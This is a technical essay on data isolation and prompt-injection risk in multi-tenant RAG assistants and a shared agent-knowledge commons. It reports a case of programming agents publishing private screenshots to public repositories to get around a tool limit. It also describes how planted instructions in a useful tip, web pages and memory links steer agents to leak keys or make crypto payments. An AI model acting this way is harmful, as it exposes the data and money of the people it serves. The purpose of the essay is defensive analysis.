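Similarity search does not keep tenants' data separate by itself. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) gave three invented tenants 100 documents each and had each tenant ask about the others' documents. Without a permission filter, 98% to 100% of these queries returned at least one passage the asker had no right to see, and with the filter none did. Of the 90 queries that contained prompt injections, 62% to 80% retrieved another tenant's data without the filter. The filter stopped all 90 because the forbidden passages never reached the model. Checking permissions added about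 19 milliseconds to a search, while the model took seconds to answer.

Arceo and Narsing define the documents that a secure search may return as

$$\{d \in D : \text{relevance}(q, d) > \theta \ \wedge\ P(u, d) = \text{permit}\}$$

where $\theta$ is the minimum relevance and $P$ is the policy that decides whether user $u$ may read document $d$. On paper, the order of the two conditions makes no difference. In practice it does, because a search returns only its top few results. If 1,000 tenants have equally similar documents and the search returns five, the asker's own documents fill an average of 0.005 of those five places, and a filter applied afterwards nearly always leaves nothing. Arceo and Narsing measured this effect. With 100 passages in the index, the top five results included all the relevant passages the user was allowed to read. With 50,000, they included 0.2%. No data leaked, but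 the assistant would have had almost nothing to work with.

Filtering late can also leak information even when the filter removes every forbidden document. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes agent-memory software that raised a document's score if it shared names with other candidates. The bug was that this step ran before the access filter. One user, Alice, saw only her own documents, but their order and scores depended on Bob's private ones. She might have been able to add a document mentioning a particular customer and learn from its score whether Bob's documents mentioned that customer too. The developers fixed the bug by removing Bob's documents before the scoring step.

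Separate indexes avoid both problems. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) reports that no attack prompt extracted another tenant's data from a design with isolated stores. It also tests stolen database credentials and shared logs, two routes that bypass the model. The drawback of separate indexes is that they duplicate data. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) points out that a partitioned design stores a document once for every role that may read it, and that a shared index filtered after search is more efficient when users may read most of the collection.

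The example assistant could sensibly use one index for each firm's files and notes, plus a shared index for the commons, which every tenant may read anyway. Colleagues within Firm A share some files but not others, so filtering during the search avoids storing the same file many times.

### Stale permissions and stray copies

Arceo and Narsing's guarantee assumes that a document's ownership tags never change after it is indexed. Documents rarely move between companies, but permissions within a company change often. Suppose a developer leaves Firm A's payments team on Monday morning and the file store withdraws their access at once. If the index copies permissions from the file store every night, the assistant will keep quoting the team's files to that developer until the next copy, or longer if the job fails unnoticed.

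The designer can use the index's permission tags for the search, then check current permissions in the file store for the few documents returned, just before the model reads them. This adds a short delay, and the assistant has to withhold a document if the file store doesn't respond. The check catches withdrawn permissions but misses newly granted ones, because the search has already excluded those documents. Missing them doesn't expose any data.

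Restricting access to a file doesn't restrict access to copies of it. If the assistant summarised a payments file in a ticket (E4) last month, the ticket's wider set of readers can still see the summary after access to the file is withdrawn. Many services also keep copies of answers to save time, and a cache that matches requests by question alone could give Firm B an answer written from Firm A's notes. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of MCP security, suggests disabling caches shared between users, or attaching a tenant's token to every request and having each component check it.

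*SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, lists logs and conversation histories as other places where private answers survive. It also warns against assuming that embeddings hide the text they represent, since an attacker who obtains them may be able to reconstruct sensitive data. The database usually stores the original passages alongside the embeddings, and the survey found no paper on protecting those passages. An index therefore needs the same protection as the documents in it, and deleting a document must also remove its passages and embeddings.

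### Failures in live services

In May 2025 the project management software company Asana introduced an MCP server that let chat assistants work with its customers' data. On 4 June it found a bug that could have shown one organisation's data to users in another. UpGuard (2025) reports that no outside attack was involved. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports that about 1,000 customers were affected and that the exposed data included task details, comments and uploaded files. Asana kept the server switched off from 5 to 17 June, according to SANS's *NewsBites* (2025).

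*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) tested another live service, MemClaw, which is the reference implementation of the paper's own design. Each tenant's agents belong to groups called fleets, and an agent with a low trust level isn't supposed to read another fleet's memories. MemClaw kept tenants separate, but a low-trust agent could read another fleet's memory by requesting it by ID. The software identified the agent correctly but then checked only its tenant. The operator fixed this the next day, and all 36 repeat attempts then failed.

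Search had a different weakness. Of 164 searches for one fleet's memories, 72 (44%) still returned a memory from another fleet. The searches used a key that could read the whole tenant, so the figure doesn't count actual breaches of permission, and a separate test found no leaks in 80 attempts. Still, testing only one way of reading the memories would have given a designer the wrong idea of how well the others worked, so search, fetching by ID, export and caches all need the same check.

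Data can also leak between tenants through internal services that customers don't see. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes a case found by Check Point Research. ChatGPT runs each account's code in an isolated container, and containers belonging to different accounts couldn't contact each other directly. But they all installed software through one internal service, where any container could leave text for another to read. Check Point combined this with planted instructions to steal a user's emails, and OpenAI has since closed the route. The containers were connected through this service before anyone planted an instruction, and a data-flow diagram that left out the service would not have shown the connection.

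### What an answer gives away

An assistant can reveal that it holds a document without showing any of it, which is what a membership inference attack exploits. Arzanipour and colleagues define the attack as a game between an attacker and a challenger who runs the system:

1. The challenger flips a fair coin. For heads ($b=1$), the challenger picks a document $d^*$ from the knowledge base $\mathcal{D}$. For tails ($b=0$), $d^*$ comes from outside it.
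2. The attacker submits a query $q$, and the system produces the answer $y$.
3. The challenger gives the attacker $q$, $y$ and $d^*$.
4. The attacker guesses the coin flip and wins if the guess $\hat{b}$ equals $b$.

The system protects membership if no attacker with realistic computing power can win with a probability that differs from one half by more than a negligible $\delta$.

The game as written favours the defender too much, because the attacker gets only one query and has to choose it before learning which document the game concerns. A real attacker usually starts with the document. For example, a journalist with a leaked incident report might question Firm A's support assistant about its details to find out whether the report is genuine. This works only if the assistant draws on internal notes when it answers outsiders. If the tenants are properly separated, Firm B can't play the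 game against Firm A's notes, because the answers Firm B receives don't depend on them.

Recent attacks are very accurate when the attacker has the document. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that the attack scores a document in the knowledge base higher than one outside it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *E-MIA* (2026) asks the assistant exam questions about details of the target document. On a biomedical collection with a DeepSeek model, its AUC was 0.995, compared with 0.80 to 0.91 for three earlier attacks. With false alarms limited to 1%, it identified 91% of the documents that were present.

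That would be nearly conclusive for a single leaked report, but less so for a search through many candidates. If someone tests 1,000 documents, ten of which are in the knowledge base, the attack correctly flags about nine of those ten and wrongly flags about ten others.

The questions have to depend on the document itself. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) found that using general questions on the same topic instead lowered the AUC by 0.11 to 0.21, and that the signal came from answers based on the retrieved text. Older attacks are less dependable. *DCMI* (2025) reports that in some set-ups one of them fell to about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, while its own attack held up better. *MRMMIA* (2026) applies the same idea to the memories that chat agents keep about their users.

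*Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) lists similarity scores, citations and the order of results as clues, in addition to the answers themselves. The example assistant can hide its scores without inconveniencing users, but hiding citations would make it harder for them to check an answer.

Most of this evidence comes from laboratories. Bodea and colleagues classed 56% of the 72 papers they reviewed as mainly about attacks and 36% as mainly about defences. They found very few tests on live systems and no experiments that applied several defences in sequence.

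Verbatim leakage is more direct. Arzanipour and colleagues say it occurs when the answer $y$ contains a sensitive item $s$ from a set $S$ within the knowledge base:

$$\exists s \in S \quad \text{such that} \quad s \subseteq y$$

In the typical attack, a user asks about a topic to make the retriever fetch certain documents and tells the model to repeat them. The answer may not be an exact copy, so the researchers also count an attack as successful if the answer's similarity to a retrieved document reaches a chosen threshold $\tau$.

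Neither test depends on who reads the output. If a developer asks for their own configuration file and the assistant quotes it, the answer meets the definition even though nothing has gone wrong. An analyst should add the condition that the reader isn't entitled to $s$. Both tests could also miss a faithful paraphrase of a secret plan, even if it revealed everything important in the plan.

### Differentially private retrieval

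Differential privacy limits how much any single document can change what a system outputs. A randomised procedure $\mathcal{M}$ has $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for any collections $X$ and $X'$ that differ in one document, and any set of outputs $\mathcal{S}$,

$$\mathbb{P}[\mathcal{M}(X) \in \mathcal{S}] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \mathbb{P}[\mathcal{M}(X') \in \mathcal{S}] + \delta$$

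A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ allows a small chance of failure. Arzanipour and colleagues suggest adding random noise to every similarity score and returning the documents with the highest noisy scores. If the retriever satisfies the definition, the model's answer can't reveal more about the collection than the retrieved set does.

They then state that the attacker's advantage is at most $\delta$. The advantage is the probability that the attacker says "present" when the document is there, minus the probability of saying so when it isn't. This bound can't be right, because with $\delta = 0$ it would promise perfect secrecy for any $\varepsilon$, including one so large that the retriever adds almost no noise. Applying the definition to both possible guesses gives the standard bound:

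$$\text{advantage} \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}$$

| $\varepsilon$ (with $\delta$ near 0) | Greatest advantage | Greatest chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 73% |
| 5 | 0.987 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 0.9999 | over 99.9% |

Adding noise to the scores can't provide the promised differential privacy if the retriever returns real documents. Suppose it returns $d^*$ on 30% of attempts at some query. Deleting $d^*$ reduces that to 0%. The definition requires $0.3 \le e^{\varepsilon} \times 0 + \delta$, so $\delta$ must be at least 0.3 regardless of the noise. The guarantee holds only for documents that the retriever almost never returns.

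Other designs add the noise while the model writes. The model might pick a next word from each of several separate groups of documents, with noise added to the count of votes for each word. *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (2026) compared one such method, DPSparseVoteRAG, with unprotected retrieval on a collection of Enron emails. The comparison used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text (lower is better).

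| Set-up | Perplexity | Leaked items |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 3.31 | 0 |
| Unprotected retrieval | 2.87 | 13 |
| DPSparseVoteRAG, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 42.17 | 0 |
| DPSparseVoteRAG, $\varepsilon = 10$ | 2.96 | 0 |
| DPSparseVoteRAG, $\varepsilon = 20$ | 2.83 | 2 |

At $\varepsilon = 1$, where the privacy guarantee is meaningful, the text was far worse than with no retrieval. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the text was good and nothing leaked in the test, so noise can evidently stop a known attack even at a setting where the formal bound rules out almost nothing.

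Noisy similarity scores can similarly reduce accuracy. In *ScoreShield* (2026), a Gemma 4 model scored 26.09 for accuracy without retrieval and only 4.61 to 6.07 with noisy retrieval at $\varepsilon$ of 1 and 10. An older Gemma model scored 54.98 with noisy retrieval and 46.36 without it, but this was at $\varepsilon = 100$, which offers no meaningful privacy guarantee.

Repeated questions make the problem harder because each answer can reveal a little more. Under the simplest accounting, the values of $\varepsilon$ add up, so 100 questions at 0.1 each come to 10. *Private-RAG* (2025) answered 100 questions within a total of 10 and still did better than a model without retrieval, but a total of 10 guarantees little privacy, as the table above shows.

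Differential privacy suits questions that many documents can help answer. *RAG with Differential Privacy* (2024) considers it viable where each document belongs to one individual, as with health records, and found that accuracy depended on how specific the required knowledge was. Thousands of support tickets could show a customer which faults are common. But only one file may contain the setting that Firm A's developer needs. A method that hides the influence of any one file will hide that setting too, so a correct permission filter is much more useful for the example assistant.

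### From a private note to a public tip

Sometimes an assistant publishes private material because doing so helps with its task. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* describes an example found by the security company Glow. Programming agents were trying to attach screenshots to code changes in private GitHub repositories, but the command-line interface they used could not do this, so they put the images in public repositories and linked to them. In 93% of cases the repository was under the developer's own username instead of the company's. In one case agents saved the workaround as a reusable skill, and many of them then used it for every ticket.

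In a commons, publishing is part of the design. Mozilla.ai's cq, the system behind the hosted store described earlier, has three levels. Under the plan in *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons* (Wilson, 2026), an agent first saves a lesson in its local store. Someone at the company can approve it for the organisation's store and later nominate it for the global commons. Before it gets there, the agent removes details specific to the company, and a reviewer for the commons accepts, edits or rejects the result. The original stays in the organisation's store whatever the outcome.

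Software checks for personal data before a lesson enters even the local store. Wilson makes this the main protection because regulators don't regard people as reliable at spotting personal data in large volumes of text. Human reviewers concentrate on accuracy, quality and whether a lesson is useful to others. This division is reasonable for personal data, but a company's secrets often contain no personal data, so the software check can miss them.

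Suppose Firm A's notes (S3) say of an invented card processor, "Larkpay changed its certificates on 3 March and instalment refunds now fail with error 7741. We have turned off certificate checking until they fix it." Certificate checking is how a program confirms that it has reached the real server. The assistant drafts a tip for the commons (E3): "If instalment refunds fail with error 7741 after a card processor changes its certificates, turn off certificate checking."

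The tip names no person or company, but a reader can still work out where it came from. The numbers here are invented.

| What the reader knows | Tenants that could have written the tip |
|---|---|
| The author uses the service | 2,000 |
| Only Larkpay's public documentation lists error 7741 | 40 |
| Few Larkpay customers offer instalment refunds | 5 |
| Only Firm A's status page reported failed refunds that week | 1 |

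Firm B, or anyone else who reads the commons, now knows who Firm A's supplier is and has good reason to think that Firm A's payment software would accept an impostor's server. A filter for personal data would remove nothing. A careful reviewer might reject the advice as unsafe, but a reviewer outside Firm A can't easily tell what the tip reveals about the firm, and will already have read the tip. A reviewer at Firm A who knows the company's suppliers and weaknesses is best placed to stop the leak.

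Wilson's process for companies includes that internal review, but individuals can nominate lessons directly from their local store. A developer at Firm A who uses a personal account for work could therefore bypass the firm's reviewer, much as the screenshots ended up in developers' own repositories.

Firm A could propose a safer version: "After a payment provider changes its certificates, update the client's list of trusted certificates." This is better advice and conceals both the supplier and the weakness, but it omits the error code, which another developer would search for. Wilson's own example has the same problem. A financial company learns that an internal risk-scoring service needs a timeout of 15 seconds instead of the documented 5. The published lesson is that internal services may need three times their documented timeout during busy periods, which protects the company but probably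 won't help many readers.

Waiting for several companies to report the same problem would preserve more detail. If the commons held back error 7741 until five unrelated tenants had reported it, the tip would no longer point to one of them. In cq, a reviewer can merge similar nominations into one entry, as in Wilson's example of three companies that had trouble with repeated messages from the payment company Stripe. But the plan also lets each contributor see which other nominations were merged with theirs. Unless that view hides the other companies' names and original wording, Firm B could nominate a similar lesson to find out who else had the problem.

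The record attached to a tip needs the same care as its text. Wilson's sample entry for the global commons includes the work email address of the employee who approved it, whose domain identifies the company. The commons could keep such details for its own audits and show readers only a random identifier.

Mistaken contributions to the global commons are hard to undo. Under Wilson's proposed contributor agreement, a company can withdraw a lesson from the organisation's store, but the licence it grants to the commons is irrevocable. Even if the commons deleted the lesson, other tenants' assistants might already have copied it into their own notes. Firm A should therefore turn certificate checking back on before it proposes anything about the fault.

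## Why defences against spam miss prompt injection

Anyone who opens a commons to strangers can draw on decades of work against spam. Search engines demote junk pages, shops delete fake reviews, and question-and-answer sites let readers vote bad answers down. Similar measures would keep most of the junk out of the example assistant's commons (S4). They would do much less against a contributor who wants Firm A's API key, because that contributor's tip can be one of the most useful in the collection.

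### Two threat models side by side

*Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) defines web spamming as deliberate action to make a page seem more relevant or important than it is. Spammers fill pages with popular search terms, build networks of sites that link to each other, and hide text from visitors by matching its colour to the background. These tricks deceive the ranking software first and may then deceive a person who clicks. If deceived, ranking software can only put pages in the wrong order, but an LLM assistant can open files and send requests.

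| | Spam | Prompt injection through shared content |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Attention, clicks or sales | An action by the assistant, such as sending out a file, or a changed answer |
| Volume needed | High, because few readers respond | One entry can be enough |
| Who is deceived | Ranking software, then a human reader | The model, while the human reader may see nothing wrong |
| What is harmed | Readers' time and the quality of the collection | The data and accounts of anyone whose assistant reads the entry |
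| How to measure the defence | The share of junk among what readers see | Whether any private data got out or any forbidden action took place |
| Cost of a single miss | One bad page among many good ones | Possibly a stolen key and everything it opens |

A search engine that blocks 99% of spam is doing well, because its users barely notice the rest. The same success rate isn't enough for Firm A, because a single tip that gets past the filter could leak the API key.

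### Spam signals and fake identities

A spam filter needs signs that separate junk from honest content, and poor quality is an obvious one. *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues, 2006) measured features such as repetitive text and title length, and its classifier found about 86% of the spam pages in a hand-labelled sample. Filters can also look for coordination. *Spotting Fake Reviewer Groups in Consumer Reviews* (Mukherjee, Liu and Glance, 2012) searches for reviewers who rate the same products at about the same time and in similar words.

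Coordinated accounts often belong to one person. Douceur named this problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) and showed how hard it is to prevent. Suppose a network admits any newcomer that solves a puzzle within a time limit, as proof that it is a separate computer. An attacker with $\rho$ times the computing power of the weakest honest member can then pass as

$$g = \lfloor \rho \rfloor$$

members, so a machine 50 times as powerful counts as 50 members. If newcomers don't all have to solve their puzzles at the same moment, one machine can solve them in turn and the number has no limit. Vouching has a similar weakness. If any $q$ members can admit a newcomer, an attacker who controls $q$ members can admit as many more as they like. Douceur concluded that a network can't realistically prevent the attack unless a central authority certifies identities.

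A hosted commons has a central operator, so it is better able to limit false identities than the networks Douceur studied. The hosted version of Mozilla.ai's cq asks users to log in with GitHub or Google, according to *cq exchange*, though one person may still hold several accounts. An operator could make false identities harder to create by asking for a payment or proof of a registered company.

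Checks like these are worth having wherever a system counts votes. But they only make a second identity harder to create, and someone who plants an instruction can work from a single account under their own name and get the votes from honest users.

### A good tip with an instruction in it

Spam defences may miss prompt injection because they look for volume, poor quality or coordination, and an injected instruction can arrive without any of these. A single entry can be accurate, useful and well rated, and still carry an instruction to the model.

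Many spam defences look for hidden text, which would catch a lot of the injections now on the web. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, confirmed 15,387 injections in web pages and server responses. About 87% were invisible to human visitors because they were in parts of the page that browsers don't display or used tiny or low-contrast text. Tips in a commons are usually plain text, so the operator can strip out formatting and invisible characters, which leaves few ways to hide an instruction, but an attacker can still write one in visible text.

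A useful entry can also be hostile. In ContextCrush, the planted rules reached developers' assistants along with library documentation the developers had asked for. In the example assistant, suppose an account holder posts a tip that correctly fixes a common deployment error. The tip also contains an instruction for the assistant to offer the developer a link to a "diagnostic page" whose address contains the failing configuration. A developer at Firm A who asks about the error could then get a working fix and a link that, as in the confused-deputy example, would send the API key to the tip's author.

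Many developers will apply the fix, ignore the link and rate the tip highly. Their ratings are honest, so a search for manipulated ratings would find nothing. The tip also came from a single account and it works, so nothing about it would trigger a spam filter.

### Ten tips out of a thousand

Even a very good filter can leave a serious risk if one success is enough. Suppose attackers submit 1,000 malicious tips and the filter stops 99% of them, so that ten remain. Assistants read one of these ten in 300 sessions and obey it 1% of the time. If the sessions are independent, the chance that this tip compromises at least one of them is

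$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{300} \approx 0.95$$

The 1% is a reasonable guess for ordinary injections. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise web pages containing 100 of the injections they had found. Closed-weight commercial models followed the injections 0.6% of the time, and small open models 4.2%. All the models followed them more often when the page arrived as plain text, which is how most retrievers would store a tip. But the test involved only simple summarising, without tools, and a complete agent might have other protections. If the rate is 0.2%, as measured for Claude Opus 5 on an indirect injection benchmark, the answer falls from 95% to 45%.

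The filter still cut the expected number of compromised sessions from 3,000 to 30, if assistants read all the malicious tips equally often. If the ten tips had been ordinary spam, their 3,000 readings would have wasted a few seconds each, which is much less serious than 30 leaked configuration files.

The weakest assumption here is that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. A model may obey one wording nearly every time and ignore another completely. In the extreme case, 1% of malicious tips always work and the rest never do. The chance that at least one of the ten works is then only about 10%, but one that works compromises all 300 sessions, so the expected number of compromises is still 30. An attacker who can rehearse will submit a tip that worked in rehearsal, which raises the risk again.

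### What cq's safeguards would catch

The plan for cq is a good test of this argument because it goes well beyond counting votes. Wilson's March 2026 proposal combines confirmations from other agents, a preference for confirmations from varied organisations, anomaly detection, human review, and automated filters that include a check for prompt injection.

Confirmations are central to the design. Mozilla.ai's launch post, *cq: Shared Agent Learning*, says "Knowledge earns trust through use, not authority." Wilson's sample entry warns that the payment company Stripe signals an error in an unexpected way when a program sends too many requests. The entry has 847 confirmations from 312 organisations and a confidence score of 0.94.

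Agents confirm an entry when its advice solves their problem, without checking whether the entry did anything else. If the Stripe entry also carried an instruction that agents obeyed 1% of the time, about eight of 847 sessions would have been compromised, and those eight agents could still have confirmed the entry because its advice was correct. An instruction aimed at one company's files would have left the other 311 organisations unharmed, so they could all have vouched for the entry in good faith.

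Wilson records the number of organisations separately because three confirmations from three organisations may be worth more than 800 from two. This defends well against Sybil attacks, provided somebody checks that the organisations are real and separate, but it doesn't help when they are real and the entry works. Anomaly detection flags contributors who account for a disproportionate share of entries, so it also misses an attacker who submits only one.

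Another worry in the proposal is "pay to pollute", where a rich company accepts financial penalties to fill the commons with advice to use its product. Wilson suggests making it cheap to confirm existing knowledge and expensive to introduce new claims, which should discourage bulk advertising. But an attacker who needs only one new claim can pay for it once and let other people's agents confirm it.

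Reputation can also be misleading. Contributors earn it when others confirm their entries, so an attacker can build it by posting a few good tips before a malicious one. An honest contributor can also pass on a stranger's words without noticing. cq has a command that makes the agent review a session and draft lessons from it. If the agent read a web page containing planted text during that session, some of that text could end up in a draft. The commons can't judge whoever wrote the page by the reputation or employer of the developer who approves the draft.

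Wilson acknowledges that reviewers can judge whether an entry looks correct, general and safe, but can't reproduce the conditions in which the agent learned it. They can still notice a strange request for a diagnostic link, so a careful reviewer may well be the best check on a visible instruction. Wilson proposes showing reviewers two or three entries at a time, which should help with fatigue. Reviewers would also lose privileges if users often flagged their approved entries, but this penalty works only if users notice the harm.

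### Filtering for injection

Wilson deserves credit for including the injection filter, which targets the right problem. In the LLMail-Inject contest, such filters stopped about seven otherwise successful emails for every one that got through. Attackers do much better against a single defence when they can test against it and adapt, but most contributors to a commons won't make that effort.

Wilson's plan applies guardrails when an agent proposes an entry, before the entry moves to a wider store, and when another agent retrieves it. Checking at retrieval is a good idea because an improved filter can catch an entry that an older one accepted. The proposal is less specific about this stage, though. It includes prompt injection among the checks on new entries, but at retrieval it lists only entries that are disputed, nearly out of date or low in confidence.

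The filter checks a new entry before it reaches the contributor's local store, so the check may run on the contributor's own machine, where an attacker can change the software to skip it. The operator of a commons therefore has to repeat the check on its own servers, even if the contributor's software reports that the entry passed.

The hardest part of designing the filter is deciding what it should look for. Each entry in Wilson's format has a short summary, a fuller explanation and an "action" for the agent to take. In the Stripe example, the action is to always check the body of a response for an error before treating it as a success. The commons exists to share instructions like this, written by strangers for models to follow, so a filter that rejected every entry containing an instruction would reject all of them.

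The filter instead has to judge whether a tip on this subject could reasonably contain the instruction. Some attacks would stand out, such as a request for the contents of a configuration file in a tip about error handling. But Wilson's categories include tool recommendations, which direct agents to outside software such as a particular MCP server. A recommendation for a malicious server would look the same as an honest one unless the filter knew something about the server.

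Searching for suspicious phrases doesn't solve this either. When Khodayari and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections, fewer than half of the 27,860 matches were real injections. The rest were harmless, such as tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection. Google had the same difficulty with a scan it reported in April 2026, and used a language model and then human reviewers to narrow down the matches. A commons for programmers would contain plenty of honest entries about prompt injection, and some might need to quote an attack to warn about it.

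### What cq has changed since March

Much of the plan had not been built when cq launched. An outside review of the code from around that time, also titled *cq*, found working local and team stores and a review dashboard, but described the public commons, identity layer and guardrails as design material. Techstrong.it reported that some developers were sceptical of the planned safeguards.

*First Line of Defense for cq* describes VIBE✓, a check Mozilla.ai has since added. When a developer asks for lessons from a session, the check sorts each draft into clean, soft concern or hard finding. It gives a one-line reason for a soft concern and offers a rewrite for a hard finding, and the developer decides. The check is meant for honest contributors who might publish a key or an internal address because they trusted the agent's draft too readily. Mozilla.ai acknowledges that a developer on a deadline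 may still approve entries without reading them, and that the check doesn't replace filtering on the server.

cq also has a formal data format now, at version 0.3.1, and *Schema* explains that every server and plugin validates entries against it. This ensures that an entry has the right structure. A hostile entry can have the right structure too.

The simplest safeguard, excluding outside contributors, has so far been the most effective one for the public commons. The commons was still closed to them when cq exchange launched, around May 2026, so its safeguards for strangers' contributions had not yet been tested in practice. The example assistant can't rely on exclusion because it accepts proposals from any account holder.

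### Spam's aims with injection's methods

Some attacks share features of both threat models. In what Microsoft calls AI recommendation poisoning, a company wants to be seen and recommended, as a spammer does, but achieves this by planting instructions for an assistant. Microsoft compares the practice to search-engine poisoning, because it promotes a site beyond its merits, and to adware, because it persists in the assistant's memory and keeps advertising to the user.

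Spam defences work better against companies that plant memories in AI assistants than against data theft, because these companies want to reach many people and so reuse similar prompts. Free tools, marketed as a search-ranking trick for language models, generate the "Summarize with AI" buttons that carry the prompts. Microsoft examined 60 days of links in email traffic, and every such prompt it found asked the assistant to remember something or to treat a site as a trusted source in future. It therefore suggests that security teams search for links to AI assistants containing words like "remember" and "trusted source".

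Reputation would have been a poor way to identify the prompts, because they all came from real businesses, including a security company. Microsoft points out that many of these businesses' sites have comment sections and forums. An assistant that has learned to treat a site as an authority may also trust what visitors write there.

Other attackers use spam to make a page easier to find and prompt injection to make agents follow its instructions. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports on two campaigns that the security company Zscaler discovered. In one, a fake site contained instructions for agents to rank it first. In the other, which SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes in more detail, a website offered a Python library and filled its hidden HTML with search terms, including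 the text of an error message. Human visitors saw a request to buy a developer key. Agents also received hidden step-by-step instructions for paying the "licence fee" in cryptocurrency.

Zscaler tried the page on an agent that could browse the web and make payments. The agent paid when it ran on 4 of the 26 models tested. The fee was a few dollars at most. Zscaler suspects the attacker kept it low deliberately, since small payments are less likely to trigger fraud alerts or exceed an agent's spending limit. The attacker's wallet had received some money but no payment of the amount the site requested, so there is no sign that the page tricked anyone's real agent.

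A search engine could have caught this page with methods from 2005, because it contained stuffed keywords and hidden text. If the same instructions had appeared in a well-written page that ranked on its merits, the search engine would have had much less evidence to detect it.

### How common injections are on the live web

Measurements so far suggest that injections are rare, mostly crude and seldom aimed at private data. In the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on 9,676 pages out of 1.2 billion web addresses, or about eight in a million. Results from two services that scan internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 injections.

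| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Improving the reputation of a product, site or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Some injections have more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total. Many of the people who wrote them were defending their sites against AI systems that copy their content. Attempts to manipulate reputations outnumbered attempts to steal data by more than 100 to 1.

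Google's scan similarly found pranks, search-ranking tricks and a page that tried to trap AI visitors by loading forever, along with a few unsophisticated attempts to steal data or delete files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) adds findings from the security company Forcepoint, including a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint thought the reuse of templates across sites suggested organised tools.

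These templates should make filtering easier, since Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 of them accounted for 95% of the injections they found. However, they searched for known phrases, so they were bound to find mostly familiar injections. An instruction written as ordinary advice to a human reader, like the EchoLeak email, wouldn't have matched. Their search would also have missed pages that showed instructions only to AI agents, and anything behind a login.

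We can also infer little about a commons from these figures, because site operators had written most of the injections in Common Crawl themselves. Only 1.8% came from user comments and similar contributions, and another 17.6% were in material such as job adverts that people had posted on someone else's platform. A web page might go months without being read by an agent that has both private files and a way to send them out. In a commons for programming assistants, most readers could be agents of that kind, so an attacker has more reason to plant injections there. Forcepoint observed that the damage an injection can do grows with the agent's privileges.

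### What identity checks, reputation and takedown still do

Spam defences still have some use against injection. Google explains the crude attacks it found by saying that attackers weigh effort and expense against benefits, and that injections used to be difficult and unreliable. An operator can make attacks harder and more expensive by making accounts expensive, limiting new contributors and removing bad entries quickly.

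There is evidence that making identities cost money reduces manipulation of ordinary ratings. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared hotel reviews on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, with those on Expedia, where only customers who had booked a room could. Hotels whose neighbours had the most to gain from fake reviews received relatively more bad reviews on TripAdvisor. Posting a fake review on Expedia meant paying for a night's stay, which apparently deterred some people.

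The earlier illustration shows how much this could matter for injection. Let attackers submit $m$ malicious tips, each with a 1% chance of getting past the filter. Assistants read every accepted tip in $n$ sessions before the operator removes it, and obey it 1% of the time. The chance of at least one compromise is

$$1 - \left(1 - 0.01\,(1 - 0.99^{n})\right)^{m}$$

| Malicious tips submitted ($m$) | Sessions before removal ($n$) | Chance of at least one compromise |
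|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 93% |
| 20 | 300 | 17% |
| 20 | 30 | 5% |

Moving from the top row to the bottom one would help an operator a lot, even with the same filter. Fewer retries also give attackers fewer chances to learn. LLMail-Inject's teams did so well partly because failed attempts had no penalty, whereas an attacker who loses a paid account after each rejected tip can't afford hundreds of failures.

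The table understates the risk in one respect. Deterrents drive away casual attackers first, leaving those who have the most to gain and take the most care. If the last twenty tips get past the filter 20% of the time instead of 1%, the chance in the third row rises from 17% to over 98%. An account holder who can test attacks privately also needs fewer public attempts, so limits on submissions will restrict them less than they restrict a spammer.

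Quick removal is harder for injections than for spam. Spam annoys everyone who sees it, and some of them report it. If an injected instruction works once in a hundred sessions, 99 developers have nothing to report, and the hundredth may never learn which tip was responsible. Khodayari and colleagues looked for Common Crawl pages with injections in an archive from a year earlier. Of the pages they found there, about 66% already had an injection. This suggests that readers put little pressure on anyone to remove injections, but it doesn't show how fast a moderator would act, because most of these injections belonged to site owners who had no wish to remove them.

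The operator of the example assistant could do better by recording which tips were in the context window whenever a safeguard blocked a web request or a suspicious link. A tip that appeared in several sessions where this happened would be worth reviewing, even if many people had found it useful.

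## Information-flow labels: turning boundaries into enforceable rules

A record of what has entered the context window can also prevent an attack if ordinary software checks it before each action. Information-flow control labels data with who could have written it and who is allowed to read it, then uses those labels to decide which actions to allow. The check doesn't depend on how a tip is worded, so attackers can't get past it by rephrasing, as they can with a detector.

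### Two labels and a combination rule

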